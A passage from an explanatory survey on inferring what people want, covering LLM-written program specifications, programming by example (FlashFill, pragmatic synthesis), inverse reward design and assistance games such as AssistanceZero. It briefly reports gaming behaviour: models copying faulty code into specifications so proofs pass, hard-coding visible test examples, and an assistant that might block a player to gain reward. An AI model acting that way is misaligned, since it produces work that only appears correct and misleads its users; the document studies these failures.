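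Wang and colleagues compared this approach with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons through the program in English and gives a verdict. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. If half of the programs were correct, 93% of those it approved would be correct. In this experiment, HoarePrompt's approval was better evidence that a program was correct than a proof based on a specification from the same model, and HoarePrompt approved far more of the correct programs.

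The estimate of a quarter is probably too low for GPT-5.5. The researchers classified specifications by running them on up to 40 tests, and 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 valid specifications were too complicated for this or gave no clear result. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method found only seven. Models might also do better with their thinking modes on. But contest problems are short and precisely worded, and ordinary requests are usually less clear.

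Copying the code is tempting partly because it makes the proof easier. In one problem, a figure starts as a single cell, and each step adds all the neighbouring cells. A correct program computed the number of cells with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used the same formula as the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the description, it defined the number step by step, which is closer to the problem statement. Frama-C then couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the formula.

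Across all three models, 22.7% of the correct programs passed verification when the models saw only the code, 18.5% when they also saw the description, and 9.3% when they saw the description but only the first line of the function. Rewarding a model for successful proofs would therefore probably encourage it to copy the code.

Hiding the code altogether isn't practical, because a proof also needs loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop), which depend on how the program works. Wang and colleagues tried having the models work out the precondition and postcondition from the description before looking at the code. This hardly changed how many wrong programs got a faithful specification. Adding up to three rounds of revision raised the share from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after revision, perhaps because some revisions moved the specification towards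 the faulty code.

It seems safer to settle the postcondition before giving any model the program, and to let later revisions change only the loop invariants. A model then can't weaken the postcondition in response to a failed proof, and the user has a fixed text to check.

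## Inferring a program from examples

People who can't write a postcondition can often show what they want. Someone with a column of dates types the month beside the first one and expects the spreadsheet to fill in the rest. Researchers call this programming by example. The examples are a specification that a machine can check, and it is sound if the user makes no mistakes. But it is very incomplete, because it accepts any output for every other input.

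A typical system works like this:

1. Its designers choose a small language of programs that suits one kind of task, such as extracting pieces of text.
2. The user gives one or more examples, each with an input and the wanted output.
3. The system finds every program in the language that fits the examples. This set is the version space.
4. It ranks these programs and runs the best one on the remaining inputs.
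5. The user corrects any wrong output. The correction becomes another example, and the system returns to step 3.

Designers want a language that can express most of what users need, but a more expressive language takes more examples to identify the right program, as *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* points out. Few users will supply even ten examples, and Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) found in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* that people didn't want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice.

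### Four ways to get "12"

Suppose the first date is "2026-12-06" and the user types "12". At least four simple programs fit this example, and two more dates show how they differ:

| Program | 2026-12-06 | 2026-1-6 | 2026-Dec-06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "12" | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Characters six to seven | 12 | 1- | De |
| Text between the hyphens | 12 | 1 | Dec |
| Second number | 12 | 1 | 06 |

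If the user types "1" for the second date, only the programs "text between the hyphens" and "second number" remain. Both give the same output for every date of this kind written entirely in numbers, so more such rows wouldn't separate them. The third date does, because a user who wants the text between the hyphens will type "Dec", while one who wants the second number will type "06".

If the user types "12" for the third date, none of the four programs fits all three examples. In a language with conditions, a program could still fit them by returning "12" if the date contains letters and the second number otherwise. That program would also turn "2026-Nov-06" into "12".

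### Storing a huge version space

Real version spaces are too large to list, so Lau and colleagues store them as combinations of simpler ones. If a user of a text editor moves the cursor from the start of row 5 to the start of row 6, the new row might be "the next row" or "row 6", and the new column might be "the same column" or "column 1". If 100 explanations fit the row and 100 fit the column, there are 10,000 possible programs, but the system needs to store only two lists of 100. When another example arrives, the system checks each list against it separately.

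Lau and colleagues call this combination an independent join. It works when every explanation that fits the row can go with every explanation that fits the column. Sometimes the parts constrain each other, as when a "paste" command makes sense only after a "cut" or "copy". The designer then has to store each valid combination or accept some impossible programs in the set. Another operation, the union, keeps alternative kinds of program in the same set. With these operations, their text editor SMARTedit often learned a repetitive task, such as numbering a shopping list, from a single demonstration.

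*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) used the same idea for the system now known as FlashFill. Its programs build an output from pieces that are either constant text or text copied from between two positions in the input. A program can specify a position by counting characters or by describing what surrounds it, such as "just after the first hyphen". Programs can also use loops and conditions.

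FlashFill stores all the programs that produce a given output in a graph. The graph has a point before the first character of the output, between each pair of adjacent characters, and after the last character, with an arrow from each point to every later one. Each arrow holds all the ways to produce the characters between its two points, and any path from the first point to the last is a way to produce the whole output. The graph for "12" has three arrows, for "1", "2" and "12". All four programs in the table are on the arrow for "12", while a program that produces the two digits separately uses the arrows for "1" and "2".

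The graph saves a great deal of space when outputs are long. For the phone number "425-706-7709", it has 78 arrows and 2,048 paths. If each arrow held ten ways to produce its stretch of the output, the graph would store 780 items and represent nearly three trillion programs. FlashFill saves more space by storing the possible descriptions of a copied piece's start separately from those of its end.

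When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds a graph for it and keeps what the two graphs have in common. If the graphs have nothing in common, FlashFill puts the examples in separate groups and looks for a condition that distinguishes the groups, such as whether the date contains a slash.

FlashFill ranks programs by simplicity. A program ranks higher if it has fewer pieces, copies text rather than inserting constants, locates positions by their surroundings rather than by fixed counts, or uses broad classes of character rather than narrow ones. In the date example, these rules rank "always 12" and "characters six to seven" lowest, but they give no strong reason to choose between the other two. Gulwani acknowledges that some of the rules are subjective.

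FlashFill works out what all the remaining programs would put in each row, fills in the top-ranked result, and highlights the cell if the programs disagree, so the user doesn't have to rely on the ranking alone. After the first date, it would highlight the cell for "2026-1-6". If no program gives an output for a row, the cell shows "??".

Gulwani tested the system on more than 100 tasks, taken from online help forums or supplied by the Excel team. It took less than a tenth of a second on average. One round was usually enough if the user began with an example of each format, and no task needed more than four rounds. The system eventually found the right program for every task that its language could express. These tests show that the search works, but they are weaker evidence of how well ordinary users choose examples. Microsoft included the feature in Excel 2013, and Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo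 and colleagues describe it as a first mass-market product of this kind of research.

### Finding an input that separates two programs

Highlighting helps only if the spreadsheet already contains a revealing row. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, present a method that can construct one. A distinguishing input is an input on which two programs give different outputs, although both fit all the examples so far. The method also needs an oracle, which is anything that can supply correct outputs, such as a person or an existing program. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe the queries it uses, which fit together roughly as follows:

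1. Find a program that fits the examples.
2. Search for a second program that also fits them, together with an input on which the two programs differ.
3. If the search succeeds, ask the oracle for the correct output for that input, add it to the examples, and return to step 1.
4. If there is no such program, check the one that remains against the full specification, if there is one.

The last check matters because the language may not contain a correct program. If it doesn't, the method ends up with a program that fits the examples but is wrong on other inputs.

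Suppose the language allows at most one addition and one multiplication, and the first example turns 2 into 4. The method might propose x + x. It then finds that x × x also fits and that the input 3 distinguishes the two, because x + x gives 6 and x × x gives 9. If the oracle answers 9, only x × x is left.

A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, searches for the program. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, explains how to express the search as such conditions. The solver chooses a line number for each operation and a source line for each of the operation's inputs. No two operations may share a line, every value must exist before another line uses it, and the finished program must give the right output for every example. To find a distinguishing input, the solver looks for a second program that meets the same conditions and an input on which the two programs'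 outputs differ.

Jha and colleagues used the method to understand deliberately obfuscated malware. In such work, the obfuscated program can serve as the oracle, since an analyst can run it on as many new inputs as needed. A person serving as the oracle will answer only a limited number of questions. The solver may also produce an input unlike anything in the user's data, such as "7-x-3", for which the user has no right answer in mind.

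Gulwani gives another reason why distinguishing inputs suit spreadsheets poorly. Two programs may differ in general but give the same output on every row the user has, and then it doesn't matter which one the system runs. For example, "second number" and "text between the hyphens" return the same text if all the dates are numeric. The choice matters again if the user saves the program and runs it on next month's data. TiCoder, described in a later section, has language models propose tests and asks the user about the most revealing ones.

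### Why the user chose this example

People usually choose examples to be helpful, and a system can use this to infer what they want. Suppose someone describes a set of strings with the example "000". They may want strings made only of zeros, or any mixture of zeros and ones. The example fits both, but a person who wanted mixtures would probably have included a one.

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) turn this observation into a calculation using the rational speech acts model from linguistics, in which a speaker and a listener reason about each other. Here the user is the speaker and the system is the listener.

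Suppose program 1 accepts only strings of zeros, and program 2 accepts any string of zeros and ones. The programs are equally likely at first, and the user can give only example A or example B. Example A is "000", which fits both programs. Example B is "010", which fits only program 2.

The calculation starts with a literal listener, who divides probability equally among the programs that fit. After A, each program has a probability of 1/2. After B, program 2 has a probability of 1.

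The next step adds a speaker who knows how the literal listener works and chooses each example in proportion to the probability that it would lead the listener to the right program. For program 1, only A fits, so the speaker gives A with probability 1. For program 2, A leads the listener to the right program with probability 1/2 and B with probability 1. Dividing each by their sum, 3/2, gives the speaker a probability of 1/3 for choosing A and 2/3 for choosing B.

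Finally, a pragmatic listener who hears A considers how likely the speaker would be to choose A for each program. That probability is 1 for program 1 and 1/3 for program 2. Dividing each by their sum, 4/3, gives program 1 a probability of 3/4 and program 2 a probability of 1/4.

| | Program 1, given A | Program 2, given A |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pragmatic listener | 3/4 | 1/4 |

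The result depends on which other examples the user could have given. In the date example, "2026-12-06" with "12" fits both "second number" and "text between the hyphens", while "2026-Dec-06" with "Dec" fits only the latter. If these are the only possible examples and the user gives the numeric one, the same calculation gives "second number" a probability of 3/4. But if the user could also have given "2026-Dec-06" with "06", which fits only "second number", then each program has an example that fits only that program, and the probabilities return to 1/2. If the user never scrolled down to the row with "Dec", they didn't choose to leave it out, so its absence isn't evidence for either program.

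Pu and colleagues tested the idea on 48 people, who had to get two "robots", one a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one, to recreate patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. Participants placed one symbol at a time, and after each one the robot guessed the whole pattern from 17,976 possibilities. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. They could show it the size of a shape by marking the corners, but with the literal robot they often had to place pebbles around the outside.

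Most practical systems rank programs in some way, so a literal listener is a weak baseline. Pu and colleagues therefore also compared the pragmatic robot with one that used a hand-made ranking. With a simulated user, the pragmatic robot needed 3.34 symbols on average and the other needed 3.8. The simulated user chose symbols exactly as the pragmatic method assumes, which probably lowered the pragmatic robot's average. The advantage over a good ranking may therefore be small, but the pragmatic method doesn't require anyone to design a ranking.

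A later study, *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023), tested both kinds of system with regular expressions, which are short patterns that describe sets of strings. It asked 30 people, mostly graduate students, to communicate patterns of zeros and ones to both kinds of system. Half could give only strings that matched the pattern, and half could also give strings that didn't.

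| Examples allowed | Pragmatic system | Literal system |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 57 of 60 tasks completed | 29 of 60 |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The literal system did badly when participants could give only matching strings, because such strings can't rule out a pattern that is too general. Strings of zeros, for example, also fit the pattern "any mixture of zeros and ones", so no number of them will eliminate it. Once participants could give non-matching strings, the literal system succeeded almost as often as the pragmatic one. It still needed more examples, with a median of five per task across the whole study, compared with two for the pragmatic system. Participants also found it mentally demanding to think of non-matching strings.

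The literal system in this study chose at random among the patterns that fit the examples. Vaithilingam and colleagues couldn't use the common rule of preferring the shortest program, because the shortest pattern accepts every string and would always be chosen. A better ranking might have narrowed the gap.

The main obstacle to wider use is computation, because the exact method has to consider every program together with every possible example. The regular-expression study had 350 patterns and 2,047 strings, or about 716,000 combinations, far fewer than FlashFill's language would require. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) uses pragmatic reasoning to produce training data for a neural network, so most of the computation happens before anyone uses the system. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) replaces the calculation with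 a ranking of programs.

### When the result is wrong

The simplest failure is that the language can't express the program the user wants. Most of the tasks that FlashFill's prototype couldn't express needed knowledge about the world, such as which day of the week a date falls on. Ideally, the system then finds no program and reports this, but it may find another program that happens to fit the examples.

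One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a directory called "pictures". The prototype had a hidden option for adding words to look for, but nobody had used it. Instead, the prototype inferred a program that identified these pages by the six slashes in their addresses. No other addresses in the spreadsheet had six slashes, so the program gave the right answer, which Gulwani presents as a pleasant surprise. But the program would also count a new page such as "/um/people/sumitg/pubs/2011/popl.html", which has six slashes but is not in the "pictures" directory.

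Users also make mistakes in their examples. In one of Gulwani's tests, the task was to turn first names and surnames into forms like "Otis, D.", and the user typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. The system found no program that fitted this example along with the others, and no condition that set Kimberly apart from Otis and Mary, so it flagged the example as a likely error and suggested "Kimberly, J." If the misspelt name had also been the only one with a hyphen, the system could have used the hyphen as a condition and learned the mistake as a rule. Lau and colleagues suggest giving programs that contradict an example a small probability instead of discarding them, so that one mistake doesn't permanently rule out the right program.

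A ranking can also put the wrong program first without any sign of an error. Pu and colleagues describe a system that was given "Richard Feynman" with the output "Mr Feynman". Because its ranking penalised constant text, it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard". It then turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram", which is harder to spot than a garbled output because it looks normal. A system that also kept the program that always writes "Mr" could have highlighted this row, where the two programs disagree. Highlighting can't help if all the remaining programs make the same mistake.

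Such errors persist when users stop checking. Suppose a program mishandles the 1% of rows in a long spreadsheet that have an unusual format, and the user checks 20 rows at random. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Users who check only the top of the sheet may be even less likely to find an error, because unusual rows often come from a different source and sit together further down.

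Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, argued that a system should explain the assumptions it has added to a request so that users can correct them. In the date example, a sentence such as "I took the second number in each date" would let the user notice a problem before it appears in any row. The user has to read only one sentence, however long the spreadsheet is, but can spot the problem only by realising that some dates contain month names.

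### What language models change

Language models have largely removed the need for a small, specially designed language. A model can write an ordinary Python program that extracts the month from all three dates, and it can interpret "Nov" as 11. The user can also add a short instruction to the examples, such as "Give the month as a number", which rules out "Dec" and would prevent the program that returns "12" for every date with letters.

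In exchange, the system loses the version space. FlashFill can represent every program in its language that fits the examples, so it can detect when those programs give different outputs for a row. A language model produces only a sample of programs. The system can run them on the examples, discard those that fail, and compare the outputs of the rest on new inputs. But matching outputs are weaker evidence here, because the sample may not include the program the user wants. If a model produces the "second number" program 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all produce it and reveal no ambiguity.

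Ranking also becomes less predictable. FlashFill's rules rank a program that always returns 12 near the bottom, but a general programming language has no such rule, and a model that has to pass the examples may write the equivalent, as some did in *ImpossibleBench*. A simple precaution is to withhold a few examples from the model and test its program on them. A program that only hard-codes the visible examples will probably fail.

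Distinguishing inputs are still useful. DafnyCert uses them to expose weak specifications, and the empty word in the previous section's rotation task was also one. With language models, a tool can search for these inputs in tasks that no small language covers, but it can only find disagreements among the programs and specifications that the model generates.

Researchers have also begun to give language-model agents the malware analyst's problem. In work from 2025, an agent starts with a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program and can request the output for any other input. After the agent writes its own version, a testing tool looks for an input on which the two programs differ, and the agent uses the result to revise its code. To do well, the agent has to choose informative inputs as well as write code that fits the examples it has seen.

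## Inferring a goal from behaviour and stated rewards

The users in the previous section chose examples to show a system what they wanted, but people also reveal their goals through ordinary actions that they don't intend as instructions. Someone who sees a colleague heading for the office kitchen with an empty mug can guess that the colleague wants coffee, and might help by mentioning that the coffee machine is broken. Knowing the goal is more useful than knowing the route, because the goal stays the same if the coffee machine moves to another room.

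Inverse planning reverses ordinary planning, which finds actions that achieve a given goal. It starts from a person's actions and looks for goals that would make those actions likely, assuming that the person is roughly rational.

### Updating on one action

The calculation needs a rule that gives the probability of each action for each goal. The usual rule makes this probability proportional to

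exp(β × value of the action)

where β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, the person almost always picks the best action.

Suppose a colleague can walk to the kitchen (action A) or to the printer (action B), and wants either coffee (goal 1) or a printout (goal 2). With β equal to 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

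| | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, coffee | 2 | 0 | e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 |
| Goal 2, printout | 0 | 1 | e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27 |

If the two goals are equally likely at first and the colleague walks to the kitchen, the probability of goal 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.

The result depends on β. If β were 0.1, the same walk would raise the probability only to 0.54, because someone who chooses almost at random might go to the kitchen for no reason. If β were 3, it would rise to 0.95.

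### Comparison with human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people judge goals in this way. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked places, and were told that it was an intelligent alien heading for one of them. The animation paused at certain points, and they rated how likely each goal was. The model penalised longer moves more, so a rational alien would take the shortest route.

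Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall, participants thought the dot was less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through the gap. The same path didn't make that place seem less likely when the wall had no gap. The model's predictions changed in the same way.

In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier moment. In a third, they saw one or more complete routes and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The first two experiments had 16 participants each and the third had 23. The table gives the correlation between the participants' average judgements and each of four models, where 1 is a perfect match.

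| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whichever goal the last move approached | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each experiment fits very well, but it isn't the same model each time, so anyone building a system on this method would have to decide which kinds of goal to consider. The simple rule in the last row nearly matches the best model in the first two experiments because most of the paths led clearly toward one goal. It does badly when the last move is ambiguous and the evidence is in the earlier route.

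Baker and colleagues also fitted β to the participants' judgements, and the best-fitting value ranged from 0.5 to 5 across the three experiments. Their results are good evidence about how people attribute goals in mazes, but not about how often those attributions are right, because the dots had no goals.

### From single goals to reward functions

People usually care about several things at once. A walker may want a short route but will go further to avoid mud. Inverse reinforcement learning represents such trade-offs by inferring a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. It takes a record of behaviour and a model of the environment, and looks for a reward function under which the behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. A machine that has learned the walker's reward function can plan a route across ground the walker has never crossed, and may find a better one than the walker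 would.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some differences between them are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. But a reward function that gives everything zero also fits, since it makes all behaviour equally good. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ng and Russell acknowledged this ambiguity in 2000, in the first paper to formally define inverse reinforcement learning.

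Systematic mistakes cause more trouble. The exponential rule treats each mistake as independent, so seeing the same mistake repeatedly makes the machine more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose ten new employees all want to print something, and all follow an old floor plan that puts the printer in the kitchen. If a machine assumes that they share one goal and applies the numbers above, each walk multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by about 3.3. After ten walks, the odds are about 140,000 to 1 in favour of coffee, even though every employee wanted the printer.

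### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write the reward function themselves, but it can omit things, just as a formal specification can. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer writes a reward function and checks that it works on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. If the reward function has no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

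The proposed method first models how designers choose what to write:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward that the robot would earn in the designer's original environment if it followed the written reward. Designers are thus likely to write rewards that work well where they expect the robot to operate, and β measures how good they are at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

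P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Z stops a candidate from scoring well just because it assigns high reward to everything the robot might do.

Two candidates for the true reward may differ only in how they treat lava. The original maps contain no lava, so V and Z are the same for both, and the written reward provides no evidence about which is right. Candidates that differ on grass usually get different scores, because the original maps contain grass. The robot is therefore uncertain about lava but fairly confident about grass.

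It can use this uncertainty to plan cautiously. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. A short route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes nine steps and crosses none. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava:

| Value of lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |
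| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, because averaging discards how uncertain the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

This rule needs a sensible zero point for each candidate. Adding 20 to both routes in the first row wouldn't change which one scores higher under that candidate, but the short route's worst case would become 15 while the detour's stayed at 11, so the robot would cross the lava. In the researchers' tests, measuring each candidate's rewards relative to typical behaviour on the original maps worked best.

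The method can also prevent some specification gaming. In one simulation, two sensors always agreed about terrain on the original maps, but on the new maps one sensor classified some squares as the target while the other classified them as grass. A robot that took the stated reward literally might go to such a square if it was closer, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

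In simple simulations with a separate reading for each type of terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor data and the designer had built no lava detector. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The cautious robot also avoids good surprises. In the table, it takes the detour even if the unfamiliar square turns out to be gold worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer about such cases, but left this for later work. The method also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the method also assumes the robot knows which rewards the designer was choosing from. The model treats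 the designer's errors as random, whereas a real designer may make the same mistake repeatedly. The simulations involved no human designers, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

A designer can provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each reward as an observation of the same true reward and combines them. This is easier than writing a single reward that suits every environment, but the robot still learns nothing about lava if none of the environments contains it.

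### Games with a shared reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person who acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a poor way to teach. A robot watching someone make coffee efficiently won't learn where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate. A good teacher would explain these things, and a good learner would ask what an unfamiliar button does.

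"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the problem of learning what a person wants as a game between the person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game. At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on a number or set of numbers, θ (theta), that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. If the person wants coffee, the machine is rewarded when the person gets coffee, not when it gets coffee for itself.

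When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the two make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that the person prefers staples, perhaps strongly. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the preference is weak.

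| The person makes | Reward | The robot makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02, and the pair gain about 4 overall. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5.

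Asking can be worthwhile for the same reason. If the person made nothing and every value of θ was equally likely, the robot's best choice would be to make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it could first ask for θ and get an exact answer, its average reward would rise to about 67.8. Asking would be the better choice as long as the penalty for asking was less than about 17.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a teacher who guides a robot around a grid with two valuable areas. A teacher who only maximised reward went to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. A teacher who chose an instructive route visited both. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions for each setting, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better when the teacher chose instructive routes.

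Real people also do a task differently when they are trying to teach it. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an experiment in which some people just did a task and others tried to show how to do it, and reports that inverse reinforcement learning can benefit from the deliberate demonstrations.

The best joint strategy depends on the person and the robot agreeing in advance on what each action will mean. People can't be programmed to follow such an agreement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem open. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that also works when the person isn't perfectly rational. The robot still needs a model of how that person behaves.

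### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. A player and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the player can see the plan. Both gain a point whenever a block is placed or removed correctly, and lose a point whenever it is done incorrectly.

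PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so the PPO assistant learned early in training to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might earn more reward by preventing the player from building.

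AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of each move from the rules of the game, but an assistant doesn't have access to the player's plan or next action. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the player's next action and the type of block at each position in the finished house. It uses these predictions to simulate the results of its own possible actions.

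With a simulated player that imitated people, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7%.

Training also required a realistic simulated player, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. Two were trained purely to maximise reward, and they predicted human actions badly. They completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. Assistants trained with these two performed worst when paired with the full range of simulated players, which is direct evidence that assuming too much rationality can make an assistant less helpful. The researchers chose a player that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play and built at close to human speed.

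They then compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants. One predicted the player's next action and took it when confident, much as code completion does. The other was further trained to imitate an expert human assistant. The first three columns of results come from tests with the chosen simulated player, and the last from tests with 16 people.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Built by assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 |
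|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times, once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They also liked how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the participant removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

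The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for chatbots, because the researchers couldn't easily apply it to this game. The game is also unusually favourable to goal inference, because the player has a complete plan that never changes and every action can be scored against it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as the goal for a coding assistant, but those tests might leave out something the user wants.

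### Goals and errors that look the same

All these methods need an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer that assumption from behaviour.

The office example is enough to show the problem. Reverse the sign of every value, and reverse the sign of β as well. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse action. Because the rule multiplies β by the value, the two changes cancel out:

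| Explanation | β | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, usually chooses well | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Wants to avoid coffee, usually chooses badly | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Wants a printout, usually chooses well | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Wants to avoid printouts, usually chooses badly | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

If the machine considers only the two reversed explanations, a walk to the kitchen raises the probability of the first to 0.77, as before. If it considers all four and they start out equally likely, the two coffee explanations each end up at 0.38. The expected value of bringing the colleague coffee is then 0.38 × 2 − 0.38 × 2 = 0, so the machine has learned nothing about whether to bring it. More walks wouldn't help, because both explanations predict each walk equally well.

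Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner is their term for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

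Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three useless explanations are then among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- At every moment, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing, and succeeds.
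- At every moment, the person wants to do anything else, and fails.

Each needs only a description of the behaviour and perhaps a few extra lines of code. No other explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward must reproduce the same behaviour.

They also conjecture that a realistic explanation would be longer, because it would have to record the strength of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the shortest description of what people do might be a list of their goals and common errors, in which case a realistic explanation would be about as short as the useless ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't rule out the reversed version of the realistic explanation, which needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

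### Assumptions that narrow the choice

If we assume that β is positive, so that people are at least somewhat better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the two reversed explanations. This assumption is reasonable for most everyday behaviour, but it leaves subtler explanations. Suppose the colleague wants a printout but has a habit of going to the kitchen that affects the choice as much as 3 extra units of value would. The probability of A is then e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88 again. A helpful machine should bring this person a printout, but the walk looks the same as that of someone who wants coffee.

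Researchers can also model particular errors, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. But somebody still has to decide which behaviour counts as an error, a decision that Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People routinely make such assumptions when they judge that a friend is acting against the friend's own interests. Their judgements often agree, but they also vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions in a survey.

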